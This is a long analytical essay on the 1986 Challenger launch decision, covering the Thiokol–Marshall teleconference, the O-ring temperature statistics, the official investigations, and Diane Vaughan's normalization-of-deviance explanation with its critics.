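| Objection | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Gas had passed an O-ring on flight 61-A at 75°F, so cold was not the deciding factor | The colder flight, 51-C, had much more soot, and it was blacker |
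| In two tests at 30°F, an O-ring had sealed quickly enough | The tests used a ring and groove in a test device, without a real joint |
| The motor only had to be above 40°F, and its propellant was at 55°F | So much propellant stays warm for many hours, while the O-rings near the surface do not |
| NASA had accepted a joint with one dependable seal since 1982 | The dependable seal was supposed to be the primary, the one that Thiokol now doubted |
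| NASA had no launch rule about joint temperature and had flown 24 times without one | None of those flights had been colder than 53°F |

The fourth objection was the most revealing because it contradicted NASA's reason for waiving the fail-safe requirement in 1983. Mulloy reasoned that if the cold disabled the primary O-ring, the secondary would still seal the joint, leaving one working seal, as NASA's paperwork allowed. But NASA had granted the waiver because the secondary could not be relied on once the joint had rotated.

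Hardy said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, though he later said he had meant Thiokol's reading of the data. He also said he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Joe Kilminster, who ran the booster program at Thiokol, told Mulloy that he could not recommend a launch over his engineers' objections. If the call had ended there, NASA would have postponed the flight.

Mulloy also complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch commit criterion, one of the written conditions for stopping a countdown, on the eve of a launch. With a 53°F limit, he said, NASA might have to wait until April. He disputed the exact words McDonald attributed to him but agreed with the thought. His complaint about the timing had some merit, since Thiokol had not asked for a temperature limit after 51-C, and Kilminster had certified Challenger's boosters on January 9 without mentioning O-rings.

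McDonald could understand the objection to 53°F, but not how NASA could accept a launch below 40°F, the lower limit that Marshall's own managers were citing.

### The reversal

At about 10:30 p.m. Kilminster asked for five minutes to confer privately. Before Thiokol muted its line, McDonald asked him to consider Hardy's point that the secondary O-ring would be in position to seal. Hardy and Mulloy took this as support for launching, but McDonald then argued with Mulloy for a delay while Utah was off the line.

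The discussion in Utah lasted about half an hour. Jerry Mason, the senior vice president, opened it by calling for a management decision. Thompson sketched the joint again for the managers but stopped when he saw that he wasn't getting through. Boisjoly tried once more to persuade them with his photographs. By his account, no engineer spoke in favor of launching. Mason then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers (Mason, Lund, Kilminster and Calvin Wiggins) made the decision without polling the engineers.

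They gave two technical reasons. An O-ring could lose three times as much rubber as in the previous worst case and still seal, and if the primary didn't seal, the secondary would. The factor of three was right for the erosion on 51-C but too high for the worst erosion, which occurred on the second shuttle flight. It also did not address Boisjoly's point about how fast a cold ring would move.

Kilminster came back on the line at about 11 p.m. and recommended launching. His fax conceded that colder O-rings would be harder and would take longer to seat, but described the temperature data as inconclusive, according to an article by the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), partly reprinted in Cherry's university course handout *Challenger*. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly, who was in the room in Utah, told the Commission that he had already had his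 say, and that he accepted management's right to decide after hearing from engineers. The NASA participants had not heard the private discussion, so they took the silence as agreement.

McDonald kept arguing. He told Mulloy and Reinartz that if anything went wrong, he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had approved a flight outside the motor's tested range. He would have canceled the launch because of the O-rings, the ice on the pad and the rough seas in the booster recovery area. Around 11:30 p.m. Mulloy telephoned Aldrich about the recovery ships but did not mention the O-rings, which he considered "a Level III issue that had been resolved". At 5 a.m. he and Reinartz told William Lucas, Marshall's director, that Thiokol had raised a concern and withdrawn it. Lucas was outside the launch decision chain and told nobody in it. Challenger lifted off at 11:38 a.m.

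### Who had to prove what

At a readiness review, contractors had to show that their hardware was safe to fly. Boisjoly told the Commission that on January 27 they had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that it was not. Lund gave a similar account:

> "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready"

He said he had not noticed the change until several days after the meeting. Richard Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly that it was impossible to prove that a damaged O-ring was bound to fail. O-rings had been damaged on several flights without failing.

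The Marshall managers remembered the meeting differently. Hardy said it was no more heated than many other discussions of flight readiness, and that anyone could have spoken. Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider. Mason said Hardy's remark had made little difference to him. Because Lund recognized the reversal only afterwards, some of this testimony may reflect hindsight.

A similar exchange took place the next morning between different people about a different hazard. Ice had formed on the launch tower overnight, and Rockwell, which built the orbiter, could not predict where it would go when the engines lit. John Peller, Rockwell's vice president of engineering, told NASA that damage was unlikely but that he couldn't prove it wouldn't happen. He testified that he never said "no-go", but did say that Rockwell could not prove the launch was safe, as NASA normally asked it to do. Aldrich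 went ahead with the launch. The Commission found Rockwell's advice ambiguous, but thought NASA appeared to be requiring a contractor to prove that a launch was unsafe. It concluded that the ice did not contribute to the accident.

The working standard for the O-rings helps explain why Thiokol's case failed. Under the original design, gas leaking past a primary O-ring was a fault at any temperature. By January 1986 both organizations had accepted erosion and some leakage, so an engineer who reported more of either was reporting nothing new. Boisjoly had to show that cold would cause something worse, and his best evidence was the O-ring damage on 51-C, which both organizations had already accepted. Thiokol had accepted it partly because it did not expect such cold again soon. That reason no longer applied, but the acceptance still served as a precedent.

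Commercial pressure is another possible explanation. Boisjoly believed that his managers were under a lot of pressure to launch, and NASA was one of Thiokol's largest customers. The two explanations are compatible, since a manager who wanted to satisfy NASA could find a respectable technical reason in the earlier approvals.

### The temperature evidence

The dispute over whether cold mattered centered on a comparison of two flights, 51-C and 61-A. By then, NASA had recovered the boosters from 23 flights. After the accident, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident plotted each flight's launch temperature against its number of incidents of O-ring thermal distress, meaning erosion, leakage or excessive heating.

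The first plot included only the seven flights with such an incident in a field joint. There were three incidents at 53°F, one each at 57, 58 and 63°F, one on each of two flights at 70°F, and two at 75°F. The points form a rough U, and it is easy to conclude from them that temperature made no difference. The second plot added the 16 flights without damage, all of them at 66°F or warmer. Simonoff (1999), a set of notes for a statistics course, lists all 23 flights, which divide like this:

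| Joint temperature | Flights | Flights with damage |
|---|---|---|
| 53 to 63°F | 4 | 4 |
| 66 to 81°F | 19 | 3 |

If temperature had no effect, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 250. This figure slightly overstates the evidence for a temperature effect because it uses a cutoff chosen after looking at the data, but the contrast is still clear.

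Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley explained that the first plot left out the undamaged flights because people felt they contained no information about temperature. The mistake is natural, since an engineer looking for the cause of damage will look at damaged parts. But finding out whether cold makes damage more likely also requires knowing how often warm flights escaped it, which a plot of only the damaged flights doesn't show. Cherry adds that the U shape depended on a single point. If 61-A had had one damaged O-ring instead of two, people might have seen the trend in the first plot too.

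The published versions of the data do not match exactly. Simonoff lists two damaged O-rings at 53°F, while the Commission's plot shows three incidents. *Analysis of the Challenger O-Ring Failure Data*, a worked statistical example, suggests that compilers were counting slightly different things. Both versions show damage on all four of the coldest flights.

### The risk at 31°F

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley estimated the chance of a catastrophic failure on a launch at 31°F, using only data from the 23 earlier flights. They used logistic regression, which estimates how a probability changes with another quantity, here temperature. In one version they counted how many of the six primary O-rings in the field joints were damaged on each flight, and in another they recorded only whether a flight had any damage. Both versions gave strong evidence that cold made damage more likely.

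"Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle: Pre-Challenger Prediction of Failure" (1989) estimated a probability of at least 13 percent that a field joint would fail catastrophically at 31°F. Waiting until the joints reached 60°F would have reduced that probability to about 2 percent. The paper also calculated the uncertainty in these estimates. At 31°F, the distribution had a mean of 16 percent and a median of 13 percent. At 60°F, the mean and median were between 0.4 and 2 percent.

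A National Research Council committee had published a similar calculation in January 1988, and its working shows where the uncertainty comes from. In *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, the Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit fitted this equation to the erosion data for field joints that had passed a leak check at 200 psi:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 8.3 − 0.17*t*

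Here *p* is the probability that a primary O-ring erodes, *t* is the joint temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, and the logarithm is natural. Each degree of cooling raises the odds of erosion by about 19 percent. The equation gives a probability of about 1 percent at 75°F, 13 percent at 60°F and 95 percent at 31°F.

Erosion alone would not destroy a shuttle, so the committee multiplied this by the chances of the further steps:

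| Step in one joint | Probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The primary O-ring erodes at 31°F | 0.95 | The equation, with a 90 percent interval of 0.5 to 1.0 |
| Gas gets past it | 0.29 | 7 of 24 eroded rings |
| The gas damages the secondary O-ring | 0.29 | 2 of 7 cases |
| The secondary fails | Unknown | It had never happened |

The last step mattered most, and there were no failures from which to estimate its probability. If a damaged secondary failed one time in four, multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives about an 11 percent chance that at least one of the six joints would fail. The committee's 90 percent interval for that case ran from 1 to 12 percent. It offered the calculation only to illustrate a method. Part of the difficulty, which no statistical method can do much about, is that 31°F was 22 degrees below the coldest earlier flight, while all the earlier flights fell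 within a range of 28 degrees.

The committee found no significant effect of leak-check pressure on field-joint erosion after accounting for temperature. It called this curious, because the Presidential Commission had blamed the higher pressure for making holes in the putty. With so few flights, the result does not rule out an effect, but it weakens the statistical case that the leak check was damaging the field joints. The committee also found that gas had leaked past 29 percent of eroded primary O-rings in field joints, but only 1.5 percent of uneroded ones. Managers had tolerated erosion as long as the ring sealed, but erosion was a sign that the ring might not seal.

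Critics doubt that anyone could have produced such an analysis on January 27, because Boisjoly later indicated that the full set of temperature data was not available before the accident. Thiokol's engineers also had only a few hours, and Lund recalled that they were still making some charts while sending others to Marshall.

It is also uncertain whether the second plot would have changed the decision. It showed that cold made damage more likely, but Marshall's managers already accepted damage and believed the joint could tolerate a good deal of it. To persuade them, an engineer would have needed to show how damage could lead to a leak through both O-rings.

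### The Rogers Commission and the House committee

The Presidential Commission, often called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, William Rogers, concluded that the decision to launch was flawed because the people who made it lacked crucial information. It made three main criticisms:

- Marshall's managers tended to contain serious problems and solve them internally instead of passing them up.
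- NASA had no system that made every level of management consider launch constraints and the waivers of them.
- Thiokol's managers reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, "to accommodate a major customer".

Jesse Moore, who headed the launch decision at Level I, testified that he had not known of Thiokol's objections. Aldrich and the launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that they had not known either. Thomas said he would not have launched if he had known. That is easy to say after an accident, but the Commission thought it highly unlikely that fully informed officials would have launched.

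Aldrich described how information about the O-rings had failed to reach him. Marshall and headquarters had discussed the problem in the summer of 1985 without going through his office, and the money for new motor casings had bypassed it too. His office did receive a formal report of every in-flight anomaly. But Marshall had changed its working standard and no longer classed erosion as an anomaly, so it filed no erosion reports.

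The House Committee on Science and Technology, in *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986), agreed that Marshall should have passed on the warning about temperature. But it thought the underlying problem was several years of poor technical decisions by top NASA and contractor personnel, rather than poor communication. All levels of shuttle management had received information about the joint, and headquarters had held at least one detailed briefing, but nobody had suggested grounding the fleet. The committee also thought that NASA's communication system circulated too much information for people to pick out what was important.

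The two bodies disagreed less than this suggests. In its chapter on the history of the joint, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident also criticized NASA and Thiokol for repeatedly increasing the damage they considered acceptable. Their accounts of who knew what could both be right, because headquarters had received the August briefing while Aldrich's office had been left out.

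The main disagreement is about whether a better-informed Aldrich or Moore would have stopped the launch. Aldrich's response to the ice is some evidence that they might not have. Rockwell's worry about it reached him directly on the morning of the launch, and he proceeded after his own engineers told him that the ice was unlikely to hit the orbiter. But Rockwell never plainly told him to stop, whereas Thiokol's first recommendation was clearly against launching. Passing that recommendation on would probably have delayed Challenger, but it would not have repaired the joint, which NASA had planned to keep flying until the new design was ready.

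The House committee also blamed pressure from NASA's goal of 24 flights a year, and admitted that Congress and the administration had helped create that pressure. The committee had itself authorized and overseen the program, and it acknowledged that it too had perhaps taken successful flights as a sign that everything behind them was sound.

### Past success as evidence

Feynman made that inference the center of his appendix to the Commission's report. He thought NASA's officials had kept taking a risk because it had not yet caused an accident. He compared this to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little evidence that the next will be safe. A run of safe flights is some evidence about risk, but far too little to justify the confidence he found among NASA's managers. They put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight at around 1 in 100,000, while working engineers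 put it nearer 1 in 100. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose only one.

Feynman's explanation differs from both official ones. Better communication would not have helped if the people receiving the information also believed that surviving earlier flights proved the joint was safe. The error also did not depend on ignorance of the joint, since Mulloy knew its history in detail. But Feynman mostly described a mistake in reasoning and said less about why competent people in two organizations kept making it.

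In 1988, the management scholars William Starbuck and Frances Milliken argued that success changes an organization as well as its beliefs. Engineers build in safety margins because they don't know exactly what a system can withstand. After many successes, the margins begin to look like waste, and managers, whose job includes cutting waste, trim them. Starbuck and Milliken called this fine-tuning. Each adjustment is a small experiment, and when nothing breaks, it becomes the starting point for the next, so people discover how much margin they needed only when something fails.

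On this account, managers can cause a disaster while doing their jobs sensibly, which is closer to the view Vaughan later developed than to the Commission's picture of managers who withheld information. The account fits the shuttle program well in some respects, such as the loss of safety staff after NASA declared the vehicle operational, but it fits the O-rings less well because nobody trimmed a generous margin there to save money. The joint had not behaved as designed since 1977, and NASA and Thiokol worked out a margin only after the damage had appeared.

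## Vaughan's explanation and the objections to it

Diane Vaughan's 575-page book on the Challenger accident, published ten years after it, argues that NASA's managers followed the rules. Its publisher describes the conclusion as "not skullduggery or misconduct but a disastrous mistake". When the accident happened, Vaughan was comparing corporate crime, police misconduct and domestic violence for a book on misconduct. She wanted another case from an organization that did not seek profit, and NASA seemed to fit. Her theory, published in 1983, was that competition and scarce resources push organizations to break rules, that their structure gives them opportunities to do so, and that regulators fail to stop them. The Presidential Commission's report on the accident described a tight budget, a crowded launch schedule and managers who appeared to have broken rules.

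### From misconduct to mistake

*Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes how Vaughan abandoned her hypothesis of misconduct at NASA. Misconduct, as she defined it, required rule-breaking, so she compared the three most controversial violations that the Commission had alleged with NASA's procedures. In the 13th month of the project, she found that all three actions had complied. She told Davies (1996), in *Risk in the rules*, that she realized at that point she "had made a tremendous mistake". She then began to reconstruct every decision about the boosters from 1977 on.

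The Commission had left an unusually full archive. Vaughan drew on more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and on transcripts of 160 staff interviews. Nearly 60 percent of the people interviewed had never testified to the Commission. Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol and Leon Ray of Marshall, who both knew the O-rings well, explained the hard parts to her by telephone. She put off interviewing the five key NASA managers until 1992, because she expected hindsight to distort their memories and wanted to know first what the documents showed. She also studied the decisions in order, launch by launch, to see each one with the information people had at the time.

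In one of the disputed actions, Lawrence Mulloy repeatedly waived the 1985 launch constraint. Vaughan found that NASA used a constraint to add a review of a problem before each launch, rather than to halt flights, and that a waiver recorded the exception made after that review.

Vaughan was right that Mulloy used an official procedure, but the test in Marshall's 1980 letter was whether the damage would recur, and he asked instead whether it was familiar. Level II also should have known about the constraint but did not. Vaughan's later statement that "rules were not violated" therefore goes too far. Her evidence does show that managers went through the required steps and thought they were complying, which still counts heavily against the view that they knowingly took a chance.

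Vaughan also reinterpreted two famous warnings, including Ray's memo of October 1977. The memo said that making "no change" to the joint was unacceptable, not that the joint itself was, and Ray later joined a team that worked on the changes he had listed. Vaughan's correction is fair, but the two memos Ray drafted afterwards were blunter, and the first warned of catastrophic failure.

Her reading of Boisjoly's memo of July 1985 is less convincing. She argued that NASA insiders would not have found the word "catastrophe" alarming, because it was an official category that covered more than 700 shuttle parts, and that engineers who wanted to worry one another used euphemisms such as "a bad day". But Boisjoly wrote of "a catastrophe of the highest order — loss of human life" (quoted in KIOS's *40 years after Challenger*, 2026). The official category also described only what would happen if a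 part failed, while Boisjoly's "jump ball" remark was also about how likely failure was.

Vaughan thought the Commission had gone wrong for much the same reasons as NASA. The Commission had three months, so it divided the work, and its members relied on staff investigators to condense the interviews and suggest witnesses. They searched the documents by keyword, which separated memos from what came before and after. Of the 15 working engineers on the teleconference, the Commission called only the seven who had opposed the launch.

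Before publication, Vaughan sent the manuscript to the people she had interviewed at NASA and Thiokol. Almost all their criticisms were minor, and several said she had helped them understand what they had done. Only Boisjoly rejected her interpretation, telling her, "You make us sound like puppets." The managers' approval is weaker evidence for her explanation because they had good reason to like a book that cleared them of misconduct.

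### What deviated from what

In Vaughan's account, the deviance began with the hardware rather than with people's conduct. In *System Effects*, a chapter on both shuttle accidents, Vaughan wrote that NASA's experts had normalized technical anomalies "that deviated from expected performance". For example, engineers had predicted that no hot gas would touch the O-rings, but it did. In *NASA Revisited*, Vaughan (2006) wrote that normalization of deviance explains how NASA accepted one O-ring anomaly and then more and more, until flying with damaged rings was routine.

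She also applied the word to conduct as outsiders see it, telling Davies that behavior they consider deviant can become normal to people inside an organization. Flying a shuttle with known O-ring damage looked reckless to the Commission, but the people who did it saw it as ordinary, and they could do so without breaking any of their own rules.

In popular use, "normalization of deviance" means habitual rule-breaking. Suppose a nurse skips a hand-washing step on a busy shift, no patient falls ill, and within a year nobody on the ward does it. Everyone there knows they are breaking a rule. Columbia Magazine came close to this meaning when it described the concept as departures from "safety protocols" becoming ingrained.

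Other short accounts of her work are imprecise in different ways. KIOS said that flights continued because the risk had not yet caused a disaster, which is closer to Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette. Vaughan rejected that comparison because the engineers were also relying on tests and calculations. A summary of Vaughan's book for a patient-safety website blamed "a tendency toward secrecy within silos", although she had argued that information could get lost without anyone keeping secrets.

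The two meanings call for different remedies. An inspector with a copy of the rules could quickly find the ward's problem, but at Marshall in 1985 would have found completed reviews and signed waivers. The hospital could fix its problem by enforcing the rule. Stricter enforcement at Marshall might have stopped Mulloy's waivers, but it would not have changed the erosion limit, which headquarters had approved.

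The meanings overlap. Vaughan thought her concept could help explain misconduct where it does occur, because people who conform to their colleagues' practices may not see the harm they are doing. The popular use reasonably extends hers, but applying it to the ward would require separate evidence, since NASA's history is mainly about people who thought they were complying.

### How the work group came to accept the risk

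Vaughan's explanation has three parts, which she called the production of culture, the culture of production, and structural secrecy. She used "normalization of deviance" for the result that all three explain, although Aerossurance lists it as the first of the three.

The production of culture is the way a group builds shared beliefs by working on something together. Here the group was the engineers and managers at Marshall and Thiokol who dealt with the boosters. Vaughan found that they repeatedly went through the same five steps. The table lists the steps from her 1996 book, with the damage on flight 41-B as an example.

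| Step | Flight 41-B, 1984 |
|---|---|
| 1. A signal of potential danger | Engineers found erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint |
| 2. An official act acknowledging the increased risk | Thiokol filed a problem report, and the subject entered the readiness reviews |
| 3. A review of the evidence | Thiokol calculated a worst case of 0.090 inch and cited a test in which a ring missing 0.095 inch had sealed |
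| 4. An official act accepting the risk | Reviewers accepted erosion below the calculated maximum, and headquarters agreed to fly |
| 5. Launch | The next shuttle flew in April and returned safely |

According to Vaughan, accepting erosion the first time gave engineers a numerical standard, and a safe flight made that decision a precedent. When they next found erosion, they compared it with that standard instead of the original design. They did real engineering analysis each time, so every acceptance came with a technical argument that they could cite at the next review.

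The sequence fits some episodes better than others. Marshall left the erosion on the second shuttle flight out of the next readiness review, so the case that set the precedent lacked the official acknowledgment. The acknowledgment was missing again by the end of 1985, but this time because NASA had accepted erosion so thoroughly that it no longer counted it as an anomaly, which fits Vaughan's theory well.

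She also explained why the damage did not alarm people more. Engineers couldn't watch the O-rings during a flight, as she pointed out to Columbia Magazine, so they learned what had happened only when the boosters came back. They would then work out a cause, make a fix, and fly again to see whether it worked. The results came to them as three kinds of signal:

- **Mixed signals:** damage followed by flights with little or none. After the erosion on the second flight, engineers planned to handle the putty more carefully, and the Commission counted no further field-joint problem until the tenth flight. It looked as if they had solved the problem.
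- **Weak signals:** damage from conditions that seemed unlikely to recur. Thiokol put the leakage on flight 51-C down to exceptionally cold weather and did not expect to see such cold again soon.
- **Routine signals:** damage so frequent that people expected it. By the autumn of 1985 the readiness reviews described erosion as within past experience, and its regularity suggested that the joint was working as predicted.

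Together, these habits of interpretation left very little that could count as bad news. If the damage fell, the group concluded that the fix had worked. If it rose, they blamed unusual circumstances, and if it stayed the same, they considered it normal. The group did respond to some evidence, since Marshall imposed the launch constraint after a nozzle O-ring on 51-B failed to seal at all. But that took damage well beyond the predicted maximum, and flights continued even then.

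### Budgets, schedules and engineering custom

Vaughan uses the culture of production to explain why this view of the risk seemed sensible to competent people. When the shuttle program began, the White House and Congress cut NASA's budget and judged the agency by its efficiency. NASA's leaders responded by watching costs and speeding up the launch schedule. Vaughan thought compromise between cost, schedule and safety was so ordinary in managers' work that they did not see it as a departure from good practice, and she did not think they weighed money against lives.

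Engineers were used to such compromises before they joined NASA. Vaughan drew on research showing that engineering schools and employers teach people to expect tight budgets and deadlines, and to accept the authority of a hierarchy. NASA's managers had also trained as engineers, and one told her that this was why they all thought alike. Their shared training helps to explain why managers and engineers signed the same risk assessments.

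In 1992 a manager on the booster project told Vaughan he recalled spending far more of each day on the boosters' parachutes than on their joints. If a parachute failed, the booster sank and NASA lost an expensive piece of equipment. "On the joints, we were just eroding O-rings," he said, and that had no serious economic consequences. The project's chief engineer told her that because a redesign cost money and time, it needed a technical finding that the vehicle was unsafe to fly. He did not recall anyone presenting one.

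Schedule pressure therefore affected which problems seemed urgent. NASA did stop flights to repair faults that clearly threatened the vehicle, such as a cracked fuel duct to a main engine. But it did not stop them to thoroughly study an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed able to withstand. On this account, engineers who doubted the joint already had a good deal to prove before January 27, 1986, when Boisjoly and Robert Lund noticed that the burden of proof had moved to them.

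### How the doubts got lost

Structural secrecy, the third part, is the way division of labor and hierarchy keep information from people without anyone hiding it. Vaughan used it to explain why nobody outside the work group stepped in. At the lowest level of the Flight Readiness Review, engineers argued for a day over thick packages of charts. By the top level, the subject was reduced to two pages and ten minutes. Senior officials knew the O-rings were eroding, but they learned this along with the work group's conclusion that the erosion was acceptable, and they saw little of the evidence against that conclusion.

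NASA's safety staff were in a similar position because they depended on the program for money and information. An outside safety panel was more independent but visited only occasionally. The panel was unlikely to hear about a problem unless engineers defined it as serious.

Mulloy's briefings after 51-C are an example of this process, because their discussion of temperature was lost between Marshall and headquarters. However, somebody has to choose what goes into a shorter version. Mulloy doubted that temperature mattered, so he may have left it out in good faith.

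Structural secrecy is most convincing as an explanation when nobody chose what to leave out. It is less convincing for the August 1985 briefing to headquarters, because Marshall evidently had Thiokol delete a sentence that specifically warned about low temperatures. A manager who thought the warning was wrong might have seen the deletion as editing, and the surviving evidence does not settle the matter.

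Vaughan said that none of the three parts of her explanation was sufficient alone. When she reconstructed the teleconference, she was surprised to find all three again, with the cold as one more anomaly for the group to accept. She concluded that conformity, not deviance, had caused the disaster.

She also noticed that the decisions kept repeating even though the people changed. She concluded that new people in the same jobs would face the same forces, so firing or transferring managers would not prevent another accident. On this view, newcomers could arrive at the lower standard without anyone teaching it to them. Her evidence does not show whether they did so or inherited the standard, because newcomers such as Mulloy worked under the same schedule as their predecessors and could also read the precedents those predecessors had left.

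### Did anyone decide to change the standard?

One summary of this history is that NASA's standard for the joint changed a great deal although nobody decided to change it. That claim rests on four premises, some sounder than others.

*There was an original standard.* The original design, the fail-safe requirement and Mulloy's own testimony all support this.

The claim that the steps were small is only partly true. The deepest erosion in a field joint before Challenger's last flight came on the second shuttle flight, so the accepted depth in those joints did not gradually increase. Instead, NASA came to accept different kinds of damage. Some steps were also large. In 1982 NASA stopped counting on a backup seal in the field joint, and the O-ring that failed to seal on 51-B had eroded to nearly twice the depth that Marshall had taken as the worst case in 1984.

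At most steps, people in readiness reviews thought they were deciding only whether the next shuttle could fly. But in March 1983 Michael Weeks signed a waiver of the fail-safe requirement for the joint. A year later, reviewers deliberately changed a standard when they approved erosion up to a calculated limit, although the design had allowed for none.

Critics can fairly object, then, that these acceptances were recorded decisions. Vaughan would agree that NASA recorded them, since the signed documents are her main evidence. Her answer is that the people who signed them believed they were applying engineering judgment to a problem they understood, not lowering a safety standard. The 1983 waiver supports her, because most of the people involved still believed the joint had a backup in nearly all conditions. The 1984 limit supports her less, because the reviewers knew that the erosion was unexpected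 and chose to permit it, though they could honestly regard the test results as a reason to revise an overcautious rule.

The claim that nobody added the steps up was false by August 1985. That month, NASA headquarters received a briefing that listed every known case of O-ring erosion, and it let the flights continue. Boisjoly had put the history together in a memo three weeks earlier and reached the opposite conclusion.

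A narrower claim survives these objections. Nobody ever had to approve, in one decision, the whole change from the original design to what NASA accepted in 1985. People approved parts of it, sometimes knowing that they were making an exception, and headquarters later accepted the combined result. Much of the change was drift, but the waiver and the erosion limit were deliberate. An auditor could have found both in the files and asked whether the reasons for them still held.

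### Power and schedule pressure

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents are unavoidable in complex systems whose parts are tightly linked. In an afterword to the 1999 edition, he objected that Vaughan had substituted culture for power. He thought that managers under pressure to launch had used their authority over the engineers, and that talk of a shared culture obscured this.

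The private discussion in Utah on January 27 supports him, since Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers and gave a large customer the answer it wanted. You could explain most of this without mentioning the history of O-ring erosion. (Some commentators have gone further and suspected pressure from the White House, but Aerossurance notes that nobody has proved it.)

Vaughan's account includes pressure, since the culture of production is largely about it. In *System Effects* she criticized the Commission for not mentioning the power that managers held over engineers and how it stifled their input. But she denied that the schedule simply overrode safety. NASA had delayed Challenger's last launch three times and the previous shuttle launch seven times. The booster engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had previously caused a two-month delay.

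These delays show that managers would stop for reasons they accepted. They are weaker evidence of what managers would do when engineers had a doubt they could not prove. Stopping for crosswinds did not require Marshall to admit that it had been wrong about the joint for years.

The timing of engineers' objections offers a better way to compare the two explanations. If managers kept flying by overruling their engineers, we should find engineers who objected and lost. Some did at the beginning, when Ray, John Miller and their colleagues at Marshall failed to get the joint redesigned. More did from the summer of 1985, when Boisjoly and Robert Ebeling began to press for action at Thiokol. Between 1981 and early 1985 there were a few warnings about the putty and the leak check, but Thiokol's engineers mostly supplied the calculations that justified flying. Vaughan's explanation therefore fits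 those middle years better, though Perrow's is the better fit for the night before the Challenger launch.

Engineers who keep losing arguments may stop objecting, as Ben Powers said his group at Marshall had done. In the files, their agreement looks much like that of engineers who were convinced, so some of the consensus that Vaughan found may have been a product of power.

### The engineers who objected

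Some engineers did not think the risk was normal. Boisjoly and Allan McDonald argued against the launch, and Ebeling was certain it would fail. His daughter Leslie, who also worked at Thiokol, told KIOS that on their drive to work that morning he beat his hands on the dashboard and said everyone was going to die.

Vaughan replied that the same engineers had produced the risk assessments for earlier flights, and that both Boisjoly and Ray had accepted the boosters as flyable until the teleconference. She also thought the hearings were one-sided, because the Commission had not called the engineers who favored launching. This seems to conflict with Boisjoly's testimony that no engineer spoke in favor of launching during the private discussion in Utah. Both could be right, because the engineers who favored launching may have been Marshall's, who were also on the teleconference.

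By the end of July 1985, Boisjoly was describing flying without fear of failure as a mistake, which is hard to reconcile with "accepted as flyable". The idea of a shared view of risk seems to describe the work group well until about then, but it overstates how far Thiokol's seal specialists held that view in the last six months before the accident.

However, the engineers still shared the group's norms about how to argue and who should decide. They based their proposed limit of 53°F on past flight experience, which had also been used to justify accepting erosion. Boisjoly accepted management's right to decide and raised no objection to the final recommendation. In March 1986 another engineer told investigators that he should have done everything in his power to stop the launch, but added, "I'm not of that grade structure or anything."

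McDonald is the hardest of them to fit into this account, because he kept arguing after his own company reversed its position. Even he took the dispute to the managers in front of him and did not try to reach Arnold Aldrich or Jesse Moore, who had authority over the launch. A norm can govern a group even if several members reject it, as long as they expect everyone else to act on it. Vaughan needs only this weaker claim to explain the teleconference, and the evidence for it is much better than the evidence that everyone still thought the joint was safe.

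### Mistake and blame

Boisjoly's complaint about puppets was also about responsibility. Vaughan understood that he was angry at what she called a "deterministic explanation", which left him no capacity to act. *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, Allinson's review of her book for a business ethics journal, made the objection in its subtitle, "The Banality and the Inevitability of Evil". If NASA's system would have led to the launch no matter who held the jobs, it is difficult to blame Mulloy for it or to give McDonald much credit.

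Vaughan mostly wanted to prevent accidents, and for that purpose her argument is sound. In a passage of her book quoted by Columbia Magazine, she wrote that mistakes are "socially organized and systematically produced". A manager's replacement would face the same budget and schedule. But this doesn't settle who deserves blame, because people can be negligent without breaking a rule or meaning any harm. Vaughan's evidence counts against the idea that managers coldly calculated the odds, but it doesn't show that they took reasonable care. Mulloy, for example, could have told Aldrich about Thiokol's objection when he phoned him that night about the recovery ships.

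McDonald worked in the same program, knew the same history and faced the same customer, and he still argued for a delay. The culture probably made the launch more likely, but it did not make everyone behave the same way.

People who suspect deliberate wrongdoing also point to what happened after the accident. NASA did not tell the Commission about the teleconference. According to Aerossurance, McDonald's memoir, *Truth, Lies, and O-Rings*, accuses some people at NASA and Thiokol of untruthful behavior in the following months. If the accusation is true, they deserve criticism. But people conceal honest mistakes as well as deliberate wrongdoing, so a cover-up is poor evidence of what they believed before the launch.

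### Was the pattern visible only in hindsight?

Vaughan accused the Commission of hindsight, but she is open to the same charge. She studied the O-rings because they had destroyed a shuttle. NASA had placed more than 700 parts in the same category of danger, and many parts behaved unexpectedly on every mission. Engineers analyzed those anomalies, accepted them and flew again, and nearly all were harmless. Someone looking for the five steps in 1985 might have found them all over the shuttle and had no reason to single out the boosters. Vaughan herself wrote that the gradual acceptance of anomalies is "part of all change". If she is right, finding it in an organization is not enough to show that the organization is in danger.

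Her method answers only half of this. By reading the documents in chronological order, she avoided judging each decision by an outcome that nobody yet knew. But she still chose to study the one part that failed. A fair test would compare the O-rings with a sample of anomalies that NASA accepted in the same way but that proved harmless.

A better answer is that a few people saw the danger in advance, and for specific reasons. By the summer of 1985, the record showed that damage on 51-B had far exceeded the predicted maximum, that engineers were raising the pressure of a leak check that some of them suspected of causing erosion, and that managers were reassured by a backup seal NASA had formally stopped counting on. These facts were troubling even without knowledge of the outcome. They suggest that one way to tell drift from learning is to ask whether people understand a problem better each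 time they accept more of it, and with the O-rings they mostly did not.

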